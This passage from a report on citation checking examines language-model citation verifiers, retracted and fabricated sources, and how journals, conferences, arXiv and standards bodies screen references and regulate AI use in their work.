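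"No support" also covers several different problems. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) lists four: the source is on another topic, it is on the right topic but never addresses the claim, it addresses the claim but the citing author has misreported it, or it contradicts the claim. Software doesn't always separate these cases. RefVerifier, a tool for peer reviewers, reserves "not supported" for sources that contradict the claim. Its label for cases it can't decide, "not enough information", therefore seems to include sources that never mention the claim. A regulator should separate the two, because a source that never mentions the claim calls for a question to the submitter, while an undecided case calls for a better copy of the source.

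### How well language models do the check

A model that often cites the wrong sources may still be good at checking citations, because comparing one claim with one text is easier. Wu and colleagues tested this in a preprint by asking three doctors to judge 284 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of the doctors 88% of the time, more often than the doctors agreed with one another on average.

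GPT-4 was thus about as reliable as a single doctor on this task, which involved short medical statements. But its judgments differed from the doctors' on 12% of pairs, while only 8% of medical citations have a major error. If a regulator used such a checker on an ordinary document, the checker's mistakes could outnumber the serious citation errors in the document.

In *RefVerifier*, Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz (2026) ran a more realistic test. Their tool extracted the claims from eight scientific manuscripts, fetched the cited papers, found the relevant passages and gave a verdict. The verdict matched a human annotator's for 71% of 145 citations. This figure is not directly comparable with the 88% because the tool had to choose among four verdicts. In most disagreements, the tool was more cautious than the annotator. For 25 of 118 claims, it returned "partially supported" where the annotator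 had chosen "supported". At that rate, a submission with forty citations would produce about eight unnecessary warnings.

Partial support also makes the published scores hard to interpret. On a set of real biomedical citations, RefVerifier was right 72% of the time if "partially supported" counted as support, and 32% if it counted as too little information. The tool can also miss the right passage. Its top three passages included the right one for 98% of claims when it searched only abstracts, but for 68% when it searched whole papers. In a separate test on 100 claims, the same model's accuracy fell from 73% to 64% when it used passages the tool had found instead of ones people had chosen.

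Some other test sets are too easy. *DeepSciVerify* (2026) evaluates a checker on 656 citation sentences paired with abstracts, including 225 that contradict their source. The test set's creators made these by having GPT-3.5 negate real sentences. Mocan and colleagues used the same set and warn that the explicit negations inflate scores. Authors who misreport a paper rarely state the opposite of its finding, and more often drop a condition or extend the result to a new group.

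Deliberately planted errors have a similar drawback. They are made to be unambiguous, so they are a weaker test of how a model handles borderline cases. *ScientistCrew* (2026) reports that, in three separate runs, an AI auditor caught every citation the team had redirected to the wrong paper and flagged no correct ones. This shows that a model can catch a clear mismatch on a technical subject, even when the wrong paper is on a closely related topic.

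Models can also detect an error and still accept the claim. In an example from *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026), a model worked out that the correct figure was 278 but accepted "300" as a reasonable approximation. This rounding might be fine in a general comment but not in a standard that sets a test threshold. In another example from the study, GPT-6.1 Sol found only partial evidence for a citation that the annotators considered correct. Whoever sets up the check has to decide how much rounding is acceptable and include that in the instructions.

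People and models tend to miss different things. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 found three irrelevant references that a human reviewer had overlooked. The models in that study missed most of the contradictions that people had found in the papers, but two models found some that the human evaluator had missed. The most promising arrangement is for software to find candidate passages and a person to judge them. One such tool, RefVerifier, took a median of 11 minutes per manuscript and returned 91% of the passages that annotators considered relevant. That percentage is probably too high, because the annotators started from the tool's own suggestions.

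### Sources that the checker cannot open

A model can't check a paper without access to its text. Mocan and colleagues tried to download 992 references cited in 23 papers and obtained a file for 57.6% of them. The success rate was 86% in computer science and physics, 52% in mathematics and 35% in biomedicine. Of the 421 references they could not retrieve, 231 had no free copy, 77 lacked an identifier and 113 had a free copy that the tool missed.

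These results are encouraging for technical claims about AI, which mostly rest on computer science papers that anyone can download. But the study did not cover law or social science, which submissions on AI policy also cite. By comparing titles, Mocan and colleagues could confirm only 93% of the downloaded files as the cited work. If the software compares a claim with the wrong paper, it will probably report that the claim is unsupported, and the submitter will be blamed for the software's mistake.

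Paywalls that show part of a text are more misleading than those that block it entirely, because the software may find nothing about the claim in the abstract or opening paragraphs and report that the source doesn't support it. The software should instead record that it received only part of the text. The regulator can then look for a library copy or ask the submitter for the relevant page.

### Retracted papers

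Baethge and Jergas point out that an author can report a source correctly and still be wrong because the source isn't valid. *When fluency outpaces provenance* treats a source's validity as a separate question from whether it exists and whether it supports the claim. The easiest case is retraction, where a journal formally declares that readers should no longer rely on a paper. The journal usually leaves the paper online with a notice, so an existence check finds a normal record with a working DOI. The paper also passes a support check if the citing author described it correctly.

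Retraction Watch, a news site that reports on retractions, maintains a large database of them, which Crossref has distributed free since 2023. Software can check every DOI in a submission against this database in seconds. The database is incomplete, and in *Weekend reads* (2025) Retraction Watch asks readers to report retractions it has missed. A reference without a DOI has to be looked up by title, which can produce the matching errors described earlier.

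*Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference*, from Retraction Watch, shows why a retraction lookup is worth adding to an existence check. It describes an article with 17 references, of which five apparently did not exist and three had wrong DOIs or links. A good existence check would have flagged all eight. Another reference was to a retracted paper, which only a retraction lookup would have caught.

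A match in the retraction database doesn't prove that the submitter was careless. The journal may have retracted the paper after the submitter cited it, or the submitter may be citing it as an example of bad research. The official has to compare the retraction date with the submission date and read the sentence that cites the paper.

### The MIT paper on AI and materials discovery

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a study of an AI tool in the research laboratory of a large American company. Toner-Rodgers (2024) reported that the company had introduced the tool to 1,018 scientists in random order. Those who had it supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, with output nearly doubling among the best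 scientists and rising little among the bottom third.

Outsiders had no obvious way to check the paper's data, because it was a preprint by a single author about an unnamed company. It still looked trustworthy because it included thanks to Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two of MIT's leading economists, for their guidance, as well as the numbers of a federal research grant and an ethics approval.

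Official bodies soon used the study. On 27 March 2025, the Congressional Research Service's *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* (2025) presented it to the US Congress as one of three case studies. Five days later, Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, cited it in a speech, *The transformative power of AI* (2025), as one of three studies supporting her point that AI may help high performers most and so increase labour-market inequality.

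MIT disowned the paper on 16 May, announcing in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Acemoglu and Autor, who had raised concerns about the research, advised against relying on its findings in academic or public discussion. MIT cited student privacy laws and did not publish its review's findings, so it has not publicly established whether Toner-Rodgers invented the data.

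Both official documents would have passed an existence check and a support check, because the paper existed and they described it accurately. MIT had begun a review in early February, several weeks before either document appeared, but it was confidential, so the documents' writers could not have known about it. A retraction lookup would not have helped either, because no journal had published the paper. MIT had to ask arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn because its author had not done so.

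The Congressional Research Service removed the case study within days and added a note explaining why. The correction changed the briefing's message. Originally, the briefing cited two studies in which AI helped less experienced workers most and a third in which it favoured scientists who were already productive. Without the third, all the remaining evidence showed less experienced workers benefiting most. The bank's website still carries Lagarde's speech citing the paper, with no correction. Her general point doesn't depend on the paper, because she also cited two other studies, about running a business and investing.

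A regulator can't investigate a researcher's data, but it can notice when a claim rests on one unreviewed study whose data nobody else can examine. That is a reason to look for a second source or give the claim less weight. Rejecting every such study would also exclude a good deal of sound research, because much of the evidence on AI first appears in preprints.

### Machine-written articles with working DOIs

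In September 2024 a colleague asked Diomidis Spinellis, a professor of software engineering in Athens, to write a newsletter summary of "Global Business Strategies in the Digital Age", an article Spinellis had not written. The *Global International Journal of Innovative Research* had published it under his name, with his university affiliation and a valid DOI.

In *False authorship*, Spinellis (2025) examined the journal's 220 articles. He had noticed that the fake article listed real references but never cited them in the text, so he ranked the articles by how many citations their text seemed to contain. Of the 53 with the fewest, he judged at least 48 to be mostly machine-written. Some carried the names of professors at well-known universities, at least two of whom had died years before the articles appeared. Spinellis suspects that the publisher used famous names to attract researchers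 who would pay to publish.

In *Identity Theft in Academia*, Dominy (2026) suggests that readers check whether a journal's serial number is legitimate, whether the DOI is valid, and whether PubMed or Google Scholar lists the paper. The fake article under Spinellis's name would have passed, because the journal had a valid serial number and Google Scholar listed the article. A search for "Spinellis business" returned the fake article first, with a link to a copy on Semantic Scholar. The DOI didn't protect against this either, because registering a DOI doesn't require proof of who wrote the article.

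Reading the article would have worked better, because it lacked the promised empirical evidence and its text never referred to the works in its reference list. An official with doubts can also write to the supposed author at an address from the university's website. The contact addresses in the fake articles were often wrong, and Spinellis thinks this was deliberate. Software meant to detect AI writing is less useful here, because honest researchers also use chatbots to polish their prose.

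The subjects of fake articles are getting closer to AI policy. Dominy reports that in April 2026 the cardiologist Eric Topol found a fake article under his name about using AI in digital health systems. Topol told his million followers, and within hours the article, the journal and the publisher had disappeared from the web. Less famous victims are unlikely to get such a quick response. After Spinellis publicised his own case, the journal involved went offline for a time and then returned with only the article under his name removed. The DOIs of all its articles were still registered when he wrote his study.

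### How repeated citation makes a nonexistent work look real

Unlike these fake articles, a fabricated reference has no article behind it, but it can also come to look legitimate. Zhao and colleagues found that once such a reference appears in a published paper, Google Scholar may create an entry for the cited work. If another author searches for the title, takes the entry as confirmation that the work exists, and copies the reference, its citation count rises from one to two.

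A high citation count normally suggests that many researchers found a work useful, so each paper that copies a fabricated reference makes it more convincing. This is how the nonexistent paper that Tay describes could reach 43 citations. Shi and colleagues' checking tool guards against this by rejecting a search result if the only evidence is an unrelated paper's bibliography that repeats the reference. An official can apply the same rule by hand.

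Real papers can gain unearned authority in a similar way. Mocan and colleagues describe Greenberg's study of a claim about muscle damage that spread through a network of 242 papers. Authors cited each other for the claim until it looked well established, although no data supported it. Five references in a submission may therefore amount to one piece of evidence or none. To find out, the checker has to follow each reference back to a paper that reports its own measurements.

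### What a regulator can find without help

The table separates what officials can discover for themselves from what they can only learn from others.

| Problem | What officials can do themselves | What they need from others |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported citation | Read the cited passage | A copy of the text, if it is behind a paywall |
| Retracted paper | Look up the DOI in the retraction data | A journal must already have retracted the paper |
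| Unreliable or invented data | Notice that the study is unreviewed and its data are closed | Someone with access to the data or the author must investigate |
| Machine-written article under a false name | Read the article and look into the journal | The supposed author must confirm or deny writing it |
| Index entry for a nonexistent work | Try to open the work | Usually nothing |

The researchers a submission cites can spot a misreported finding at once, but their help is underused. *Pandora's Box* recounts how two malaria researchers, Carlos Chaccour and Matthew Rudd, received a letter that criticized one of their papers and cited their earlier work for claims it did not support. They suspected a machine had written the letter and went on to examine more than 730,000 published letters for similar signs. A regulator could send the key sentence of a submission to the cited researcher and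 ask whether it is accurate.

Retractions and investigations often come after a submission has arrived, so one lookup at the start isn't enough. Officials who checked the materials paper in March 2025 would have found nothing wrong, but by June they would have found MIT's statement. A regulator should repeat the lookup shortly before it publishes a decision. It should also record which papers the decision relies on, so it can find the affected passages if one of those papers is later discredited.

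## How journals, conferences and preprint servers screen references

Academic publishers have begun to check reference lists with software and to punish authors whose references turn out to be false. The checks would work fairly well for public bodies, but most of the punishments would not, because a journal can reject a paper, whereas a regulator usually has to consider whatever it receives.

### Screening at submission

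Publishers that screen references prefer to do it when a manuscript arrives, before reviewers spend time on it. The publisher Frontiers built its own tool, which looks for hallucinated references and for citations of retracted or irrelevant work. The tool flags about 5% of manuscripts, some of them wrongly, according to the *Nature* feature *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026). IOP Publishing runs a tool from the company Grounded AI on submissions to all the journals it owns.

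Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, relies on plagiarism software. It flags references that only partly match published bibliographies, and she looks those up by hand. In January 2026 she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions because of fake references. This is one editor's count over one month, but the journal's subject may partly explain why her rate differs from that of Frontiers. Zhao and colleagues also found their highest rate on SSRN, the archive whose subjects are closest to AI policy.

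The AI conference ICLR had GPTZero screen more than 700,000 citations in submissions for its 2026 meeting. The software flagged 9,000 of them for people to check, in about 1,000 manuscripts, or about one in twenty of those submitted. The organisers told Naddaf and Quill that they rejected every paper found to contain a hallucinated reference but would not say how many there were, so outsiders can't tell how many of the flags were correct. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026) says an earlier investigation reported hallucinations in 60 of 300 sampled submissions, or one in five. Nobody has explained the gap, but the one-in-twenty figure is based on far more papers.

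Grounded AI says its tool flags roughly ten times as many citations in manuscripts sent to publishers as in published work. This suggests that journals keep many of them out of print, though the company has a product to sell and journals reject many of those manuscripts for other faults. Zhao and colleagues tracked preprints to their published journal versions and found that 85% of the fabricated references remained. Journals may therefore reject many papers with false references but seldom remove such references from the papers they accept.

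Naddaf and Quill looked for fabricated references that still get through screening. Grounded AI's tool scanned more than 4,000 publications from 2025, drawn equally from five large publishers, and ranked them by risk. *Nature*'s reporters then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. In 65 of them, at least one reference pointed to a work that did not seem to exist. In 22, the suspicious references were real. The reporters could not determine whether the suspicious references in the other 13 were real. Some of those 13 cited regional journals in languages other than English.

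The 65 publications are 1.6% of the sample. *Nature* scaled this up to more than 110,000 of the year's roughly seven million publications. This rough estimate is more likely too low than too high, because the tool had found some risk in a few hundred more publications that the reporters did not check. All five publishers said they already check references during screening and editing.

### Why peer reviewers miss false references

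Peer reviewers judge a paper's methods and conclusions, and journals rarely ask them to look up its references. Fabricated references look plausible, so reading the list without looking them up would not help much. Bienz and colleagues checked the proceedings of four supercomputing conferences and found that between 2% and 6% of the 2025 papers cited a work that the researchers could not find or reworded the title of a real one. They found neither problem in the 2021 proceedings they used for comparison.

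Reviewers can miss even a reference list that is almost entirely false. Retraction Watch describes an article about mental health after bowel surgery in *Digestive Diseases and Sciences*, a Springer Nature journal, in which 12 of the 14 references did not exist. A psychologist at a Sheffield hospital could not find two of them. The hospital's librarian, Jessica Waite, looked in the cited journal issues, found different articles there, and then checked the whole list.

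The author said she had accidentally submitted an old draft containing references added by AI tools, some of which she had kept to verify later. She also said that a brain injury affects her attention to detail. She then sent Retraction Watch a new list of 21 sources, of which its reporters could verify only four, and later a third list of 25 that all appeared to be real. The article's claims stayed the same while its references changed so completely that, as with Deloitte's Australian report, it is hard to see what those claims were originally based on.

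Telling reviewers to look for false references may not be enough either. In 2025, NeurIPS instructed its reviewers to flag hallucinations, and each paper had at least three reviewers.

### The dispute over NeurIPS

GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues list 100 citations that the company's staff confirmed as hallucinated. They give the number of affected papers as 51 in one place and 53 in another. More than a dozen of the citations come from a single paper. One citation credits a paper to "John Doe and Jane Smith", and two others list the authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others".

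The company's broad definition covers any citation with an error that is typical of language models and rare among people, such as a real paper with authors added or a reworded title. About a dozen of the 100 give the title of a real paper with the wrong authors or publication details, so this report would class them as misattributed rather than fabricated. GPTZero found no match for another reference, but the team that cited it responded that a mistake had occurred when they generated it. They supplied the correct reference, a real paper with the same first author but a different title and year.

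The true number of fake citations is probably well above 100. GPTZero says it found hundreds and published only some of them, which fits the estimate by Russinovich and colleagues. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* notes that GPTZero used the analysis to promote its product. But each citation the company published includes a comment on what was wrong, so anyone can check its work.

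The NeurIPS board disputed the significance of the findings more than the count. It said that even if 1.1% of papers had incorrect references because of language models, their content was not necessarily invalid (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). For example, an author might have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked for a formatted reference. The blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) sarcastically presents this reply, in its full title, as an admission that the field isn't serious. The post asks whether organisers should reject such papers or let the authors correct them.

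The board is right that a false reference doesn't prove an experiment wrong. Its explanation fits the misattributed citations well but is less convincing for those that resemble no known paper. According to Shmatko and colleagues, hallucinated citations are grounds for rejecting a paper or revoking its acceptance under the conference's own policy. In its statement, the board did not commit to revoking any acceptances.

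### Rejection after acceptance

The 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) was much stricter, rejecting more than 100 accepted papers after its organisers found during final checks that they cited nonexistent works. Software flagged possible problems, and senior organisers then confirmed them. ACL said it was rejecting the papers "with sincere regret", although some authors might already have made travel plans. The association's executive decided that the papers must go through the normal resubmission process.

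The organisers said they could use an automated system at this stage because the papers no longer had to be anonymous. Reviewers had already caught many nonexistent references, and those papers were rejected. But the rules protecting anonymous manuscripts apparently delayed the systematic check until after review.

Publishers' penalties vary. Springer Nature told Naddaf and Quill that it withdraws submissions found to contain hallucinated references. Sage and Taylor & Francis may ask for a revision instead if the errors don't affect the conclusions or suggest wider misconduct, and Wiley may raise minor issues with the author. Johnston does not let authors resubmit the rejected work to her journal.

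Many publishers also require authors to disclose their use of AI, but these disclosures reveal little about references. All four supercomputing conferences had such a rule, and Bienz and colleagues found no disclosure of using AI to generate citations. In one paper, the authors disclosed using AI only for grammar, but a web address contained a tag that ChatGPT adds to its links.

### arXiv's ban and its monthly limit

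arXiv does not send papers for peer review. Volunteer moderators check that each one is a suitable piece of research, and its rules make every author responsible for incorrect references, whatever tool produced them. In May 2026 it announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. Examples include hallucinated references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, argued that in such a case "we can't trust anything in the paper", 404 Media reported.

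arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, explained the procedure to CERN Courier (2026). A detection algorithm picks out suspect papers, and readers can complain about those it misses. After a year the author can ask for reinstatement. In some cases arXiv will then accept only work that has passed peer review, typically until the author has submitted three such papers. It normally holds all co-authors responsible, provided they agreed to be listed. For a team of thousands, it would leave the main penalty to the team and look closely at the person who submitted the paper.

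Critics doubted that arXiv could enforce the ban across so many papers. One pointed out in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) that arXiv's stated mission is to share research quickly, not to check its quality.

In October 2026 arXiv also limited each submitter to two new papers a month, with no more than three active at once. Boboris (2026) announced the limit in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Submissions had doubled in two years to 40,363 in September, and these generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Dietterich told Gault (2026) that a relatively small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and delaying everyone else's.

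The limit applies to whoever submits the paper, so large groups can take turns, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out. Submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). But October is a day longer than September, and the daily rate rose by only about 1%. One month is too short to judge the policy. The limit can only help indirectly with checking references, by giving moderators more time per paper.

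### After publication

After a paper is published, the journal can correct it, retract it or leave it unchanged. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, got an alert that a dental journal had cited him. The cited title resembled that of one of his preprints, but the reference named *Nature* as the journal and had a DOI that did not lead to the preprint. He reported it in January 2026 on PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers, and the journal corrected the reference in March. One of the paper's authors told Naddaf and Quill that the faulty citation came from a language model and did not affect the conclusions.

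Chris Graf, Springer Nature's research-integrity director, said the publisher corrects a paper with hallucinated citations if the authors can document how the error arose, for example through a translation tool, and show that the rest of the paper is reliable. More often, he said, such citations reflect broader problems with the content. Publishers have retracted several papers and books with hallucinated citations. Cabanac wants journals to publish a warning promptly and then decide whether to correct or retract the paper.

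Investigations into false references can be slow. Springer Nature was still looking into a paper with 12 nonexistent references when Retraction Watch wrote about it. Michał Wójcik, a neuroscientist, has reported more than 500 papers with broken or mismatched DOIs on PubPeer, but a comment there doesn't oblige a journal to act. An official who finds a false reference in a published article therefore shouldn't assume that the journal has looked into it just because there is no correction.

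### Do harsh penalties punish honest mistakes?

An author may ask a chatbot only to tidy a reference list and not notice that it has changed the titles. A rule that rejects any paper with a hallucinated reference treats this author like one who invented the sources. Joint responsibility can be even harsher, because it can bar a co-author who never touched the list from posting papers for a year. Most affected papers contain only one or two fabricated references, so most of the authors punished would probably be careless rather than dishonest.

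ACL's organisers hold that authors must check every source, so it makes no difference whether a person or a model made up the reference. Dietterich argues that unchecked model output casts doubt on the whole paper. arXiv requires incontrovertible evidence, which should spare authors who merely mistyped a title. Graf's policy gives authors a chance to explain.

Mohammad Hosseini and David Resnik, who study research ethics, think that whether citing a nonexistent work is misconduct depends on how the paper uses its references. They would treat it as misconduct in reviews and bibliometric studies, where the references are data that directly support the findings. In other papers, Hosseini still expects a public correction, even if the findings are unaffected.

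Dietterich's argument is strong when a paper contains a chatbot's instruction to insert real data. It is weaker when one reference in forty is false, because that shows nobody opened the source but is little evidence about the quality of the experiments. ACL's decision is easier to defend than a ban because it kept unreliable papers out of the proceedings without barring their authors from submitting again. Penalizing individuals requires better evidence of what went wrong, especially since even careful checkers disagree about whether a reference is chimeric or misattributed. It is too early to know whether either measure makes authors more careful.

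### What a regulator can borrow

| | Journal or conference | Regulator running a consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Power to refuse | Can reject a paper over one reference | Usually has to consider the comment |
| Author | Gives a name and usually an employer | May be anonymous or use a false name |
| Influence over the author | Most authors want to publish again | Many people may never comment again |
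| Sources | Mainly research papers | Many websites and government documents |
| Confidentiality | Manuscripts are usually confidential during review | Comments are usually public |
| Corrections | Can make acceptance depend on them | Can ask for them |

Bans and rate limits would achieve little in a consultation, because commenters could use another name or write through an association. They could also deprive the regulator of useful evidence from people who can't afford researchers. The regulator can instead disregard the false reference and consider the rest of the comment. This works for anonymous comments too, since anyone can look up their sources. Trade associations and law firms that comment regularly have reputations to protect, so a public note on the docket that a source could not be found might make them more careful.

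The screening process needs less adaptation. Regulators can use software to flag references for people to check, as ICLR and ACL did, though people will have more to check because submissions cite many websites. Regulators can start as soon as comments arrive, without ACL's concerns about anonymity. Publishing the comments lets outsiders check references too, much as Waite looked up an article's references for a colleague.

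Bienz and colleagues suggest that authors supply a DOI or a PDF for any source that is hard to find. This would suit regulators because so much of their evidence is grey literature, but a PDF does not prove that a source is genuine. One of the untraceable references in their study had an exact match on ResearchGate, a website where researchers share papers. The document had bullet points instead of paragraphs, its figures were empty, and someone had uploaded it on the citing paper's submission deadline. An official who receives a copy should therefore check who published it and when.

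Commissioned reports are much more like journal papers, because a ministry knows which consultancy wrote the report, can return a draft and can withhold payment until someone has checked the references. If Australia's employment department had screened Deloitte's draft as a journal screens a manuscript, it could have asked for corrections before anyone relied on the report.

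## Rules on AI use and sources in standards committees

A standards committee knows its members and can turn down their proposals, so it could require checked references more easily than a regulator running a public consultation. The main bodies that write AI standards don't appear to require them. Their recent rules mostly protect confidential drafts or limit machine-written text, and leave each contributor to check that cited studies exist.

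### How a contribution becomes a standard

Much of the international work on AI standards takes place in SC 42, a subcommittee that ISO and IEC run jointly. Suppose an expert in one of its working groups proposes a minimum light level for face-matching tests and cites a paper. This is the best time to challenge the paper, because nothing yet depends on the proposed level. If the group accepts the proposal, the level goes into the working draft. National standards bodies later comment on the committee draft and the draft standard, so an expert outside the group can object through their national body if the text still cites the paper. By the final draft, national bodies can do little except approve or reject the whole text, and few would reject a standard over one source.

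Some proposals take shape before they reach SC 42. NIST, the US government's measurement and standards laboratory, collects comments on a topic and turns them into a "zero draft", a detailed proposal for a standard. Its first full zero draft, on how to document AI datasets and models, appeared in July 2026. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) explains that the finished version will go to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If both committees take it up, NIST becomes one of many contributors. A study cited in a comment to NIST could therefore influence a draft before the international experts start work. They could still trace the study to that comment, because comments to NIST become part of the public record.

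Errors can also spread from SC 42 to Europe. The European Commission notes that European standards can adopt international ones in full and that European standards work relies on them where possible. A requirement based on a false reference could therefore gain the legal effect of a harmonised standard, even if nobody in Europe proposed it.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the internet's technical standards in public. Anyone can post an Internet-Draft, a working document that expires after six months. If a working group adopts the draft, participants debate it at meetings and on an open mailing list until they reach rough consensus. An approving body then decides whether to publish it as an RFC, one of a permanent series of numbered documents. The RFC production centre edits the text but not the technical content, so it is unlikely to check whether a study supports a claim.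 Before approval, anyone with time to read the mailing list can write to it to challenge a cited study.

### The joint IEC and ISO guidance

IEC and ISO released version 2.0 of their guidance on AI in 2026, and ANSI's *ISO and IEC Publish Updated Guidance on the Use of AI* (2026) announced it to American experts in June. The guidance applies to all officers and experts in the two organisations' technical work. Two of its instructions could stop a false reference. IEC and ISO allow experts to use AI for research but tell them to "check the sources and underlying materials". They also tell experts to verify the output of any generative AI tool that the secretariats or a national member provides.

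Other permitted uses of AI depend on who supplied the tool. "Individual tools" are those that experts obtain themselves, including free chatbots, personal subscriptions and open-source software. National standards bodies and the two secretariats supply all other tools under secure licences.

| Use | Individual tools | National member's tools | ISO/IEC tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and brainstorming | Yes | Yes | Yes |
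| Drafting emails | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recording, transcribing or translating meetings | No | Yes | Yes |
| Editing the text of a draft | No | Maybe | Yes |
| Producing or editing charts of research data in a draft | No | Maybe | Yes |
| Translating a draft | No | Maybe | Yes |

"Maybe" means that the answer may depend on pilot projects and later decisions by the organisations' members.

These permissions make more sense as protection against leaks than against false evidence. Experts may use any chatbot for research and emails, which are probably the easiest ways for an invented paper to reach a committee. An expert could ask a free chatbot for a study of night-time errors and paste the reference into a message to the working group without checking it. This would break the instruction to check sources, but nobody is responsible for detecting it.

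A secure licence keeps a draft confidential but does not make a model's references more accurate. A licensed editing tool could insert a made-up reference into a draft standard, as an app did in Topaz's paper, so the instruction to verify its output matters.

IEC and ISO provide no procedure for either check. They don't require contributors to supply a DOI or a copy of a source, and they don't make anyone responsible for looking up the references in a contribution. They also don't explain what a committee should do if it has already adopted a requirement whose source turns out not to exist. Experts have no explicit duty to disclose that they used AI to help with a contribution, although transparency is one of the guidance's five principles.

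The guidance also sets no penalty of its own for misuse. Anyone who suspects misuse can raise it with the committee's officers. Participants must follow the IEC or ISO code of conduct, which IEC and ISO interpret as requiring participants to avoid misinformation when they use AI. A committee could perhaps treat a false reference as a breach of the code, but it is unclear whether an honest mistake would count.

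Organisations with so many committees may not be able to expect volunteers to read more than a few pages of simple advice. But this advice leaves reference checks to the contributors, who often have the least reason to doubt their own references.

### Confidentiality limits on checking

The guidance also limits how experts can use AI to check someone else's references, because it bars them from entering copyrighted, confidential or other sensitive material into unlicensed AI tools, whether free or paid. The rule mentions IEC's work but not ISO's, which the Japanese translators took to be an oversight. An annex removes most of the doubt by prohibiting any use of IEC or ISO content in individual tools.

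An expert therefore can't upload a colleague's contribution to a commercial reference checker or ask a personal chatbot whether the cited paper supports the proposed light level. They can still do an existence check by searching Crossref for each title, because the title of a published paper isn't confidential. A support check by a language model is harder, because the model needs the draft's claim and the cited paper's text, which is usually under copyright. Running an open-source model on a laptop would keep both private, but the guidance seems to forbid this too, because it classes open-source software as an individual tool.

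The secretariats could resolve the conflict by licensing a reference checker for all committees, which the guidance does not prevent. Until then, the simplest option is for contributors to check their own reference lists before submitting.

Other standards bodies have similar restrictions. ASHRAE, which writes standards for heating and ventilation, prohibits entering content from its publications into any AI tool. W3C's *Use of Large Language Models in Standards Work* (2026), a note by the web consortium's Advisory Board, warns that confidential information could leak and advises particular caution with free products. The board also warns of "subtle falsehoods" in machine-written text, but leaves each individual responsible for their own output.

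Copyright rules at IEEE SA, the standards arm of the engineering association IEEE, limit what people can show each other, even when no AI is involved. According to IEEE SA's *Copyright FAQS for Working Group and Activity Chairs*, a working group may not display or distribute another publisher's material without permission, even for discussion, and a claim of fair use is not enough. A member who finds that a paper cited in a proposal contradicts it can describe the finding aloud but can't put the page on the screen until the copyright owner agrees, unless IEEE published the paper. The others can still look up the paper themselves, so the rule slows a joint check but doesn't prevent it.

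IEEE SA's recent rule changes give people a formal chance to object to a source. When a draft goes to a ballot, voters can comment on informative content, such as a bibliography of background reading, as well as on the requirements. The changes also cover AI transcription. A meeting's officer may use an approved AI application to help write the minutes but must then delete the recording. If a member mentions a study aloud and the minutes leave it out, nobody can later trace what persuaded the group.

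### The IETF debate about disclosure

On 7 February 2026 Nick Hilliard complained on the IETF's general mailing list about "AI slop emails" in several working groups. Some participants seemed to be giving a group's discussions to a language model and pasting its replies back to the list. Hilliard's main concern was the burden on everyone else, since a model can produce a reply in seconds while people need time to review a complex technical argument. Hilliard feared this would eventually burn people out. Moriarty (2026), in *AI slop "contributions" to IETF working groups*, replied that she makes the same complaint to her students, telling them she can't be the first person to read their assignment.

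The thread grew to more than 80 messages. Bob Hinden supported requiring authors to disclose when they had written an Internet-Draft with AI, but not when they had written an email with it. John Levine expected the people whose drafts suffered most from AI to lie about using it. Some would not know enough English to understand the rule, and others might get a bonus from their employer for every published RFC. Levine didn't oppose asking for disclosure, but wanted the IETF to be ready for people who ignored the rule.

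Carpenter (2026), in *AI slop "contributions" to IETF working groups*, replied that there would be no shame in ticking a routine box. Carpenter suggested asking authors whether they had used AI and, if so, whether they had personally verified its output. Carpenter also disclosed that ChatGPT had produced the message's attachment.

Levine is right that disclosure won't identify the worst contributions. Bienz and colleagues found much the same at supercomputing conferences, where no author disclosed using AI to generate citations. Carpenter's second question is more useful for references, because it asks authors to confirm that they checked them. Asking everyone would be better still, since people also copy false references from each other. The question might lead careless authors to open their sources before ticking the box, though dishonest authors could still tick it without checking.

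Carpenter then worked on a proposal for the whole RFC series, and its disclosure rule became weaker with each round of comments. In May, the abstract of *Guidelines for Ethics of RFC Authorship* (Carpenter, 2026) still mentioned guidelines for "disclosing the use of artificial intelligence". By June, the proposal, now titled *Guidelines for Assignment of RFC Authorship* (Carpenter, 2026), had changed "must" to "is expected to" and marked the entire rule as an open issue. Authors would remain entirely responsible for AI-generated content, but would be expected to disclose AI use only if it had created a substantial part of the document. They would not need to disclose using it for translation or grammar correction.

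This threshold would miss the most common problem, one or two false references in a document that people mostly wrote. The guidelines would also apply only to the final text, not to the earlier drafts that had persuaded the working group. Each branch of the RFC series could set different rules. The IETF's online tracker listed no sponsoring branch for the June version, so it was still one person's proposal.

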